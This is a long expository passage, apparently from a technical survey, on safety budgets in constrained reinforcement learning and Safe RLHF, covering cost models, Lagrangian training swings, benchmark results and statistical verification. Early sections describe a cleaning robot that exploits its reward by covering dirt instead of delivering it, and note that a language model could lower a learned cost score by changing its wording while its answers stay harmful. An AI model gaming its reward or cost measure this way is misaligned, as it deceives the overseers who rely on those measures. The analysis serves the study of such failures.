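She then trained an agent on the sensor score for 500 episodes in one fixed layout. Its final policy covered dirt twice and delivered nothing, with a sensor score of 23. To stop this, she added a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt and a further 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. These are the only two ways to improve the sensor score without a delivery, so for every episode:

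rise in sensor score = deliveries + cost

If the cost can never exceed a cap K, it follows that:

deliveries ≥ rise in sensor score − K

This bound holds in every episode, not just on average, and it shows what an indicator can achieve when its list is complete. With K = 0, each cell that stops looking dirty must correspond to a delivery. A looser cap guarantees much less, since K = 2 would have allowed the original agent's two covered cells. An idle robot satisfies the bound at any K because its sensor score doesn't rise.

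Osei never ran the version with a cost budget. Her second agent instead had a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost. Its final policy covered no dirt and made two of four possible deliveries, again with a sensor score of 23. She describes the policy as free of both hiding and abandonment, but its reported cost is 1. Since it covered nothing, it must have ended the episode carrying undelivered dirt. The original agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its sensor score rose from 20 to 23, but the study reports a rise of 2.

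The cost function may also explain only part of the improvement. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the original agent's, apparently with the penalty still in place. The penalty discouraged hiding, but the agent seems to have needed examples to discover honest cleaning.

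Osei's original agent exploited its reward, and an agent can exploit a gap in a cost function in the same way. If the robot had a broom that could sweep dirt off the grid, it could raise its sensor score without making a delivery or incurring any cost. The equation would then no longer hold, and the guarantee would fail even with a cap of zero. Osei could write a complete list because she had designed every action the robot could take.

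### Learning the cost from people

Nobody can write such a list for a language model, which can cause harm in too many ways to enumerate. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied Ray and colleagues' suggestion to this method and learned a cost function as well:

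1. Crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. They compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together, so that harmful answers score above zero and safe ones below.
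4. Reinforcement learning raises the reward while an adjustable fine keeps the average cost within a limit.

The original aim was a cost of at most zero for every answer. Dai and colleagues considered that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with an average. With x for the prompt, y for the answer, R for the reward model and C for the cost model, the problem is:

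maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

An episode is now a single answer, and the average cost must be at most −d. The developers choose d to control how likely harmful answers are.

This constraint resembles the one in Safety Gym, but it limits an average score rather than a rate of harm. The cost model converts a score C into the probability that an answer is harmful using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−C)), so a score of 0 means 50%, 5 means over 99%, and −10 means less than 0.01%. Suppose nine answers in ten score 1, which makes each about 73% likely to be harmful, and the tenth scores −9. The average is 0, so the model complies with d = 0. A larger d requires a lower average, but no value of d determines the share of harmful answers. A hazard indicator would score each harmful answer 1 and every other answer 0, so its average would equal that share.

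Dai and colleagues used the method to train Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, and 2.45% after the third round. The constraint was only one of several causes of this drop, because each round had newly labelled data, and from the second round researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. Dai and colleagues separately compared the adjustable fine with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. GPT-4 judged that none of the fixed weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable fine did.

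They also tried using the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost. This is closer to a hazard indicator, but it reduced harm much less. The comparisons evidently helped because they showed the algorithm which of two answers was worse, even when both had costs on the same side of zero.

### What a learned cost gets wrong

A learned cost function can respond to the wrong features of an answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that Dai and colleagues' cost model reacted to alarming words more than to meaning. One prompt asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock. The answer was that you can't realistically do it without a lockpick and should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model gave this a score of 0.80, on the unsafe side. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". The paper also reports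 the opposite error, in which harmful answers pass because they avoid alarming words. A language model trained against such a cost could lower its score by changing its vocabulary while its answers remained harmful.

These are selected examples, and Pandit and colleagues were proposing a replacement model. Their mathematical objection is weaker. They argue that because five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero. But in the training formula that Dai and colleagues print, every comparison comes with the labels of both answers, so each label counts four times when there are five answers. If all five are safe, the formula's optimum keeps even the worst of them at or below zero. A real cost model can still make this mistake, but the number of comparisons doesn't make it inevitable.

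### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

An average can hide bad cases with any cost function, but negative scores make this worse. An episode's cost in Safety Gym can't go below 0, whereas an extremely safe answer in Safe RLHF can score below 0 and offset an unsafe answer's positive score. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model gives two answers with scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model complies even though one answer is unsafe.

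Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces each score C with max(C, 0), so safe answers count as 0 and can't offset unsafe ones. The average of these rectified scores is zero only if no answer is unsafe, so a limit of zero restores Dai and colleagues' original aim. Training rewards every answer for helpfulness and also penalizes the unsafe ones. The penalty's weight rises as long as unsafe answers keep appearing and never falls, though Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training stable.

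One experiment began with a model whose average score was already within the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training on the average did not make the model any safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. The table gives the main results for two language models.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost score | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
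| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction training only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was almost seven points below zero, but the same cost model classed 23% of its answers as unsafe, which the average alone doesn't show.

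The two right-hand columns come from different sets of prompts, so the gap between them doesn't measure the cost model's error. The GPT-4 column still matters because the cost model used for the other column also guided the training. An agent may learn to score well on the model used to train it without becoming safer, and an independent judge is less open to that. RePO also did better under GPT-4's ratings, but GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe, so RePO was far from meeting a limit meant to cover every answer.

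Other researchers have kept the learned cost and changed the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes one that holds with a stated probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward and cost as the model generates an answer. Both methods still depend on the learned cost being accurate, so neither would correct a cost model that wrongly scores a locksmith's advice as criminal.

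### When the limit is learned too

Safe RLHF has a stated limit, although its units are obscure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) considers robots and cars for which nobody has written down the cost function or the budget. The training data consist of comparisons between pairs of episodes and a label marking each episode as safe or unsafe. An episode counts as safe if its true cost is within the true limit. The algorithm is not given that limit, and the learned cost uses zero as the boundary instead.

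The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Dai and colleagues also used. In this model, the probability that people prefer one episode to another depends on the difference between their scores. Li and colleagues point out that it ranks episodes well but can get the distances between scores wrong, which can distort the average. Suppose the limit is 20 and three episodes have true costs of 10, 15 and 60. Relative to the limit, these are −10, −5 and +40, which average about +8, so the policy is over budget. A model that scores them −10, −5 and +8 ranks them correctly and puts each on the correct side of zero, but the average of its scores is about −2, so the policy appears to comply.

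Li and colleagues argue that robot costs often have this shape, because one collision tends to leave the robot in a position where it will collide again. They tested the effect on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks and measured the true average cost of each trained agent, including one trained with the true cost function.

| Task | True limit | Trained with the true cost | Trained with the standard learned cost | Trained with Li and colleagues' learned cost |
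|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

With the standard learned cost, the agents exceeded the true limit by 20% to 35%. Li and colleagues interpret this as the agents satisfying the constraint they had learned, which was looser than the real one. An agent can exceed the true limit this way just by maximising reward up to the learned one, without discovering a clever trick.

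Their remedy is to train the cost model to score unsafe episodes above some positive number δ, instead of just above zero. This stretches the scores on the unsafe side and raises the average. On the Goal task, δ = 1 worked best, while 0.1 was too small to correct the problem and 2 made the agent too cautious. The method also adjusts δ during training by comparing the share of episodes that the cost model classifies as unsafe with the share labelled unsafe.

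The approach assumes that human feedback contains no mistakes or inconsistencies, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers had an agreement rate of only about 67% on safety. If people disagree about which episodes are safe, they disagree about the budget, and training determines the number without anyone choosing it.

A constraint can also be learned from demonstrations. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) repeatedly trains the best policy under the current cost function, then raises the cost of what that policy does while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit. In the idealised version, this continues until only the expert's behaviour is feasible. The reward has to be known in advance. Otherwise, one can't tell whether the expert avoids something because it is forbidden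 or because it earns little reward.

This bears on Ray and colleagues' conjecture that "don'ts" transfer well. A cost function learned this way may penalize not only dangerous behavior but also anything the expert had no reason to do. If the expert never entered the left half of a warehouse because all the parcels were on the right, the learned cost could forbid the left half, and that rule would be useless once the parcels moved.

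### What a reviewer can still read

With a hand-written indicator, a reviewer can read the list of hazards and the budget. If the cost is a neural network instead, the reviewer faces millions of parameters or more, and the budget no longer has a fixed meaning. Gaurav and colleagues note that multiplying the cost function and the limit by the same number gives an equivalent constraint, so they fix the limit at a convenient value. A limit of 25 on such a cost is no more informative about safety than a limit of 1. Gaurav and colleagues also suggest that constraints can be easier to interpret than rewards. This can hold even for a learned constraint on a small grid, where one can shade each cell by its cost and see which areas are forbidden, but there is no such map for a language model's answers.

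Writing the constraint in ordinary language recovers some of what the hazard indicator misses. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), a person describes in a sentence what the agent must avoid, and a language model uses that sentence to predict the cost of each step. Anyone can read the sentence, but the budget applies to the predicted costs, so a reviewer still has to check how often the predictions match what the sentence means.

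For Safe RLHF, a reviewer can read the 14 categories of harm and the instructions to the crowdworkers, and compare the cost model with human labels. Dai and colleagues trained a version of the model on data from all three rounds, and it correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or harmful. That may be accurate enough to guide training, but it is too crude to certify the result, because the 14% error rate is almost six times the 2.45% of answers that people labelled harmful at the end.

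The 2.45% is the easiest number in the study to interpret, and it doesn't depend on the cost model. People following written instructions labelled that share of the answers to a known set of prompts as harmful, so the figure has the same form as Safety Gym's 2.5% of steps. A developer could state the budget as a limit on this share and use the learned score only for training. The crowdworkers' labels would then be the hazard indicator, and a reviewer could dispute the categories, the prompts or the percentage without interpreting the cost model.

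## Whether training meets the budget, and how to check

Setting a budget of 25 violating steps per episode doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will meet it. Training algorithms estimate the policy's expected number of violating steps from a limited number of episodes, adjust the policy and repeat, so the final policy may average more or fewer than 25.

### Why the cost swings

Most algorithms use the adjustable fine, the Lagrange multiplier λ. The versions that Ray and colleagues built for Safety Gym repeat a short cycle:

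1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy (30 episodes for the Point and Car robots, 60 for Doggo).
2. The algorithm averages the episode costs.
3. It changes the policy slightly to increase reward − λ × cost.
4. It adds η × (average cost − 25) to λ, and resets λ to zero if the result is negative.

If the step size η is set to 0.001, a batch that averages 45 violating steps raises λ by 0.02, and one that averages 15 lowers it by 0.01.

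Suppose the two-route robot starts out always taking the shortcut, with λ at 0. Each update changes λ by 0.001 × (expected cost − 25). It also changes the probability of taking the shortcut by 0.05 × (4 − 60λ), where 4 − 60λ is the shortcut's advantage over the detour after subtracting the fine.

| Update | λ | Probability of the shortcut | Expected violating steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 60 |
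| 3 | 0.105 | 99% | 59 |
| 6 | 0.181 | 36% | 21 |
| 8 | 0.153 | 0% | 0 |
| 12 | 0.053 | 0% | 0 |
| 14 | 0.006 | 15% | 9 |
| 16 | 0 | 54% | 32 |

At update 6 the cost is already under budget, but λ is nearly three times its break-even value of 0.067. The robot therefore keeps choosing the detour more often, until it never takes the shortcut. λ needs several more updates to fall below 0.067, and by then it is dropping so fast that it reaches zero just before the cost climbs back above 25. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) explains the swings in neural-network training the same way. Once the policy is safe, the multiplier falls, the reward again dominates the updates, and the policy exceeds the budget again.

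The sixteen policies from update 0 to update 15 have an average cost of about 24, which meets the budget, but six of them have costs between 39 and 60. Costs above and below the budget are likely to cancel out like this because each update adds η × (cost − 25) to λ. If λ ends up where it started, the differences from 25 must have added up to zero, or to less than zero if λ hit its floor on the way. The rule therefore pulls the average cost over training towards the budget, but it doesn't ensure that any individual policy meets it.

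In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, the agent keeps switching behaviour after training, and this switching produces the required average cost. Ordinary training ends with one fixed policy, and whether that policy is safe can depend on when training stopped. Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the cost rate, but acknowledge that a run with large swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although it is clearly less desirable.

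Achiam reports in his thesis that a small change to the update makes training in Safety Gym much more stable. The change uses PID control, the method behind many cruise controls, to make the fine depend on the current excess and its trend as well as on the accumulated past excess. The current-excess term damps the swings, and the trend term can keep the cost from overshooting.

The data used for each multiplier update also matter. Roy and colleagues updated their multipliers once every 2,000 steps, using only data from those steps. When they instead updated very often from a large store of experience, much of the data came from earlier versions of the policy, and the multipliers overshot.

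### Constrained policy optimisation

CPO has no fine that carries over from one update to the next. At each update it works out a new penalty coefficient as part of a small constrained problem:

1. From the latest batch, it estimates the current expected cost and how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost.
2. It considers only policies close to the current one, within what is called a trust region, because the estimates become unreliable further away.
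3. Among those with an estimated cost within the budget, it chooses the one with the highest estimated reward.

CPO should keep the policy close to the budget throughout training because every update includes the constraint. Achiam describes CPO's guarantee as "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The guarantee assumes good estimates, and in practice the estimates come from a neural network and a few dozen episodes.

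### Safety Gym's results in 2019

Ray and colleagues tested both approaches on their eighteen constrained environments, with three training runs (seeds) in each. They compared two standard algorithms without constraints, PPO and TRPO, with a version of each that adds an adjustable fine, and with CPO. To average over environments, they divided each score by that of unconstrained PPO. For violations, they divided the algorithm's excess over 25 violating steps by PPO's excess. If PPO averages 125 violating steps in some environment, a violation score of 0.026 means an average of 27.6 steps, and a score of 0.593 means about 84.

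| Algorithm | Return | Violation at the end of training | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two algorithms with an adjustable fine came close to the budget but achieved only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. Their small violations may be partly noise. An average below 25 counts as zero violation rather than a negative one, so random error around a true mean of 25 produces a small positive score.

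CPO earned more reward but removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to approximation errors. They infer that these environments are harder than those in CPO's original tests, where it did better than a Lagrangian method. They tuned every algorithm by hand and warn that none of the scores shows the best an algorithm can do.

The averages also hide large differences between robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian reached 0.565 of PPO's return with a violation of 0.014. With the four-legged Doggo, it reached 0.054 of PPO's return, and PPO-Lagrangian reached 0.0, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk and reach goals with that robot. CPO's return with Doggo was 0.552, but its violation was 1.065, so it exceeded the budget by more than PPO did. No algorithm both did Doggo's tasks and kept to the budget. These are early baselines, and later algorithms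 have improved on them.

Unlike the violation score, the cost rate in the last column covers all of training. A policy can comply at the end of training after being over budget for most of it. If an agent averages 60 violating steps per episode for its first 2,000 episodes and 25 for the next 8,000, its final policy meets the budget, but its cost rate is 0.032, above the limit of 0.025. Violating steps during training do no harm in a simulator, but a factory robot that learned on the job would commit every one of them in the real world. Ray and colleagues add that standard algorithms without a memory of past experience can't reduce the number of these steps very far, because they must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

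### Meeting the budget by abandoning the task

A robot that stands still in a safe place meets almost any budget, and the Doggo robot trained with PPO-Lagrangian shows that training can produce behavior not much better than that. Roy and colleagues' agent with five simultaneous requirements met all five but never learned to reach its goal. It is a clearer example because the cause is easier to see.

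Their algorithm rescales the multipliers so that the weights on the five constraints and the reward add up to 1. While the agent is still breaking constraints, the constraints take nearly all the weight. Once it has found a trivial behaviour that satisfies all five, it would have to go through policies that break some of them to reach one that also does the task. The added goal-reaching constraint gave the agent a reason to do so. The agent learned even faster when the main reward, which also includes a term for getting closer to the goal, used the larger of its own weight and that constraint's weight. With this change, an agent in a much bigger game world met four constraints and did its task, although training took up to 50 million steps.

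Roy and colleagues rescaled the multipliers to keep training stable even when the agent can't meet a requirement. In another experiment, they required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and after 7.5 million steps replaced this with a requirement it could meet. With ordinary multipliers, the fine for touching the ground grew without limit, the network's estimates diverged, and performance collapsed and never recovered. With rescaled multipliers, learning remained stable. A multiplier that keeps growing can therefore be a useful warning that no policy meets the budget, or at least that the algorithm can't find one.

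### A comparison from 2026

Liu, Zhang and Cong trained agents with a budget of 25 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, five that involve running under a speed limit and three that involve navigation. They tested SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms that reuse stored experience, each with an ordinary adjustable penalty (Lag) and with a PID-controlled one. They also tested CVPO, CPO and CUP, which are constrained algorithms that work differently. For each algorithm, they trained five agents per task and ran each agent for 100 test episodes.

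| Algorithm | Tasks with an average cost above 25 | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 4 of 8 | 195.3 |
| TD3-Lag | 3 of 8 | 72.9 |
| SAC-PID | 3 of 8 | 34.1 |
| TD3-PID | 2 of 8 | 32.4 |
| CVPO | 1 of 8 | 25.1 |
| CPO | 6 of 8 | 61.1 |
| CUP | 2 of 8 | 119.4 |
| SAC-SGPC | 0 of 8 | 14.4 |
| TD3-SGPC | 0 of 8 | 15.6 |

The comparison with CPO and CUP isn't quite fair, because both learn only from fresh experience and were still improving when training stopped after one or three million steps. Ray and colleagues had trained CPO for at least ten million steps.

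SAC-Lag's 195.3 comes from the HalfCheetah running task and has a standard deviation of 389.3. These figures are almost exactly what would result if four of the five agents had hardly any violating steps and the fifth had about 975 in every episode. The rewards fit the same pattern, with one agent running far faster than the others. If so, none of the five agents was close to the average of 195, which combines four safe policies with one far over the limit, just as an average over training can combine safe and unsafe stages of the same policy.

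The last two rows show the researchers' own method, which adds a second penalty. During training, the method tries small random changes to the agent's chosen action. If a learned cost estimate predicts that the chosen action is over the limit and that a nearby one is safer, the penalty moves the policy towards the safer action. The penalty's multiplier never falls, so it applies at full strength whenever the policy goes over the limit again.

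With this second fine, average costs were well within the budget on every task, and the reward was usually competitive. On the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, SAC-SGPC averaged 12.6 violating steps with a reward of 25.6, while the best reward of any method was 26.8. SGPC kept its advantage when Liu, Zhang and Cong tightened the budget to 15 and to 5 on four of the tasks. At a budget of 5, TD3-Lag averaged 390 violating steps on the Hopper running task, while neither version of SGPC averaged more than 3 on any of the four. The researchers designed SGPC themselves, so others need to confirm the size of its lead. The other methods' failures are less surprising, since Tetteh and Fleming also found that most of their agents were over budget on average.

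### Keeping to the budget while learning

In a simulator, only the final policy matters. For an agent that learns in the real world, a few researchers have tried to keep the expected cost within budget from the first episode, or nearly so.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, add a shield between the policy and the robot. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts each episode with a risk allowance equal to the budget, or slightly less.
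2. For each action it might take, the policy states how much future cost it wants to allow.
3. A second network, the backup critic, estimates the lowest future cost that is achievable after each action.
4. If the policy's choices would use more than the remaining allowance on average, the shield mixes in the safest known action with just enough probability to bring the average down.

Suppose the two-route robot's policy always chooses the shortcut, which has an expected cost of 60, when the allowance is 25. The shield replaces the shortcut with the detour 7 times in 12, which brings the expected cost to exactly 25. A traditional shield, which blocks unsafe actions, would never allow the shortcut.

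The guarantee depends on the backup critic. If its largest error anywhere is Δ, the expected discounted cost is at most

budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the second term is 200Δ. An error Δ of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound. To add less than 1, the error must be under 0.005 for every state and action. Nobody can verify an error this small for a neural network in a complex environment, especially early in training.

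In experiments on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs each and budgets of 10 or 5, ProSh stayed under budget throughout training on two running tasks, and after a short initial period on two tasks that involve driving in circles. On the two Goal tasks, its average cost was mostly below the budget of 5, but some runs went over, and it earned less reward than CPO on the Point version. Most of the other algorithms exceeded the budgets. The main exception was a version of Sootla and colleagues' running allowance, which kept to the budgets but earned almost no reward on the Goal tasks.

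*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions. The robot's response to its actions is unknown, so the algorithm samples many possible versions of the physics. It then uses only policies whose expected cost is within a slightly tightened budget in every version. If one of the samples is close enough to reality, the policy is also within the true budget. As data accumulate, the algorithm corrects the samples that don't fit the data, and the range of permitted policies grows.

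Under the theorem, with high probability, the policy in every training episode has an expected cost within the budget. The theorem assumes that the designer starts with a model of the physics, knows a limit on that model's error, and has at least one policy that is safe under every version of the physics within that limit. Vignola and colleagues argue that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without prior knowledge. Individual episodes may still exceed the budget, because the guarantee covers only expected cost.

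The number of samples the theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the robot's state. For one moderate choice of the other quantities in the formula, three state variables require about 24,000 samples, and six require about 200 million. Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and used 30 samples. On two simulated balancing tasks, their algorithm stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that used only the average model exceeded it on both.

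They also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car, where the cost was the energy lost in collisions with a stack of tyres. The car started from a policy trained on recorded drives. It earned more reward than that policy and stayed within the cost limit in all three runs. This version used neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### When the algorithm's 25 is not a count

An algorithm can also meet a different budget from the one its designer wrote down. Many algorithms use a critic, a network that predicts future costs, and critics usually apply a discount factor, γ. If the limit of 25 is applied to the discounted cost with γ = 0.99, it permits violations on about a quarter of steps. Twenty-five violating steps spread evenly over an episode have a discounted cost of only about 2.5.

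Changing the limit to 2.5 corrects the scale but not the timing. Measured from the start of the episode:

| Behaviour in a 1,000-step episode | Violating steps | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Violates at a steady 2.5% rate | 25 | 2.5 |
| Violates on the first 3 steps only | 3 | 2.97 |
| Violates on the last 500 steps | 500 | 0.65 |
| Violates on every step after the first 138 | 862 | 24.98 |

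Under a discounted limit of 2.5, the robot with 3 violating steps fails and the robot with 500 passes. Under a discounted limit of 25, even the last robot passes. Some algorithms average the critic's predictions over states from the whole episode, not just its start, which gives late violations more weight but leaves the limit on the wrong scale.

Ray and colleagues use an undiscounted sum and Roy and colleagues use a plain average, which both avoid the problem. Roy and colleagues also use a discount factor of 0.9 in the critics for their smaller environment, so discounting affects how the policy learns to avoid hazards, but not the algorithm's check of whether the budget is met.

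Liu, Zhang and Cong define their constraint as a discounted sum with a limit of 25 but report test costs as episode totals. Several of their navigation agents averaged close to 25 violating steps, which suggests that the code converts between the two scales. ProSh's theorem bounds a discounted cost, so it doesn't bound the number of violating steps. For any algorithm, a reviewer can check the result by running the trained policy and counting violating steps over whole episodes.

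### How many episodes a check needs

Suppose a developer fixes the policy after training and runs it for n new episodes. The average cost over those episodes will differ from the expected cost by chance, so an average of 20 doesn't prove that the expected cost is at most 25.

If a version of the two-route robot takes the shortcut a third of the time, its episode costs are 0 or 60, with a true mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 60 × √(1/3 × 2/3), or about 28.3. By the normal approximation, the margin for a one-sided 95% confidence limit after n episodes is 1.645 × 28.3/√n. This margin equals 5, the distance between the true mean and the budget of 25, when n is about 87.

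With 87 episodes, though, the test average will be above 20 about half the time, and the upper limit will then be above 25. The developer needs about 275 episodes for a 90% chance of passing.

The normal approximation also assumes that the sample accurately reflects how much costs vary, which fails if the worst episodes are rare. Suppose the robot normally averages 18, but in one episode out of a hundred it gets stuck in a hazard for all 1,000 steps. Its true mean is then over budget, at about 27.8. A test of 87 episodes has a 42% chance of containing no such episode, in which case the policy will probably appear to average 18.

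Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without assumptions about how costs vary within their range. For independent episodes with costs between 0 and R, a one-sided 95% margin of m requires

n = R² × ln(20) / (2m²)

With R = 1,000 and m = 5, that is about 60,000 episodes. If the developer could show that no episode exceeds 60 violating steps, the same formula would give only 216. Most of the difference between 87 and 60,000 therefore comes from not knowing how bad the worst episodes are. A hard limit on every episode, such as a controller that ends the run after a set number of violating steps, would greatly reduce the number of episodes needed to verify the average.

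The table gives the margins for sample sizes from the literature. The normal approximation margins are for the robot with costs of 0 or 60, and the Hoeffding's inequality margins are for costs ranging from 0 to 1,000.

| Episodes | Where this number occurs | Margin, normal approximation | Margin, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Roy and colleagues, each test during training | 14.7 | 387 |
| 30 | Ray and colleagues, one batch for Point or Car | 8.5 | 223 |
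| 60 | Ray and colleagues, one batch for Doggo | 6.0 | 158 |
| 100 | Liu, Zhang and Cong, each trained agent | 4.7 | 122 |
| 500 | Liu, Zhang and Cong, five agents together | 2.1 | 55 |

These numbers are adequate for drawing learning curves and comparing algorithms, which is how the researchers meant to use them. None is enough to support a claim of "at most 25" using Hoeffding's inequality, because every margin in the last column is larger than 25. With the normal approximation, 100 episodes are just enough if the true mean is 20.

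The same arithmetic makes some of the 2026 results less conclusive. SAC-Lag's averages of 25.9, 26.9 and 27.1 are all within sampling error of 25, even if we treat the 500 episodes as independent. Under the same assumption, five of CPO's six averages above 25 are too high to be sampling error.

When a developer tests many versions of a policy, one may appear to meet the budget by chance, especially if the cost swings during training. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut half the time, for a true mean of 30. In a test of ten episodes, it has a 38% chance of averaging 25 or less. If the developer tests three such policies, there is a 76% chance that at least one will appear to comply. The developer can use small tests to choose a policy, but the evidence that it meets the budget has to come from new episodes that played no part in the choice.

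Testing a claim about an algorithm requires several training runs as well as many episodes. If one agent in five exceeds the limit, as SAC-Lag's results on HalfCheetah suggest, running more episodes with the other four will not reveal it. Even if all five agents comply, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the algorithm fails in fewer than 45% of training runs. If only three agents are trained and all three comply, that bound rises to 63%. A company that deploys one particular policy can test that policy thoroughly instead, but has to repeat the test whenever it retrains.

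The number of episodes needed also depends on how close the true mean is to the budget. By the normal approximation, it is 87 for a true mean of 20 and about 2,200 for a true mean of 24. If the true mean is exactly 25, no number of episodes is enough, and the best policy under a budget of 25 usually uses the whole budget. A developer who has to demonstrate "at most 25" should therefore train with a lower budget. For the two-route robot, training with a budget of 20 reduces the expected reward from 7.67 to 7.33.

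## Whether a budget met in training holds in deployment

Suppose a developer has trained a policy with a margin and run enough fresh episodes to show that it averages at most 25 violating steps per episode. That result applies to the simulator that generated the episodes. The same policy may average a different number of violating steps in another building, or on a robot with worn tyres.

A policy that uses its whole budget has no room for such a change. The two-route robot takes the shortcut five times in twelve and averages exactly 25 violating steps. In training, the detour was always open. If a pallet blocks it on one delivery in ten in deployment and the robot then takes the shortcut, the shortcut's share rises from 41.7% to 47.5%. The average rises to 28.5, which is over budget even though there was no fault in the training.

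### What the result depends on

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts changes by the part of the decision problem they affect, including the starting states, the dynamics and the observations. For a budget, at least three more conditions matter:

- **Starting states:** the layouts and positions in which episodes begin, and how often each occurs.
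- **Dynamics:** how the robot and its surroundings respond to an action, which depends on friction, payload and wear.
- **Sensors:** what the policy observes in a given state.
- **Other agents:** how people, vehicles and other robots move. People may also change their behaviour once they are used to the robot.
- **Episode length:** a robot that violates on 2.5% of steps has 25 violating steps in 1,000 and 50 in 2,000.
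- **Policy version:** the exact network that the developer tested, before any retraining.

Safety Gym does little to test whether a budget met in training holds in deployment. Its random layouts all come from the same distribution, and Ray and colleagues didn't divide them into a training set and a test set, so good results don't show what happens when the distribution changes. They note that their software makes it easy to create such splits, and they suggest using the level 1 and level 2 versions of a task to study agents that move to an environment with different safety requirements.

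*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter split, with goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the space during training and mostly near the edges during evaluation. It moves everything because an agent may handle a few held-out goals by interpolating between similar goals it has already met.

*A Unified Taxonomy* warns that a benchmark's difficulty labels describe settings of one environment and aren't a common unit for comparing shifts. It measures the damage from a shift as the percentage of its training score that an agent loses, which works for reward but can mislead for a budget. If the limit is 25, an expected cost that rises from 2 to 10 grows fivefold but stays within budget, while one that rises from 24 to 27 grows by only an eighth but exceeds it. A test of shift should therefore report the cost itself next to the limit.

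### How fast the promise can decay

To calculate how much a small change in the dynamics can matter, suppose the policy, the starting states and the hazard indicator stay the same, but the transition probabilities change. For any state and action, the old and new probabilities differ by at most e in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event.

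1. Imagine two copies of the robot, one in the training environment and one in deployment. They start in the same state and share the same random draws as far as possible.
2. On each transition, the probability that the copies separate is at most e. By step t there have been t − 1 transitions, so the probability that they have separated is at most (t − 1)e.
3. While the copies are together, they have the same costs. Once they separate, their costs on any step differ by at most 1. The expected cost of step t can therefore rise by at most (t − 1)e.
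4. Adding this up over the episode gives

rise in expected episode cost ≤ e × (0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)) = e × T(T − 1)/2

With T = 1,000 and e = 0.0001, the bound is about 50. A policy with an expected cost of 25 in training could have an expected cost of 75 in deployment, even though no transition probability has changed by more than 0.0001. To keep the rise below one violating step, e would have to be about two in a million. The bound grows with the square of the episode length because in a longer episode the copies have more chances to separate and more time to accumulate violating steps afterwards.

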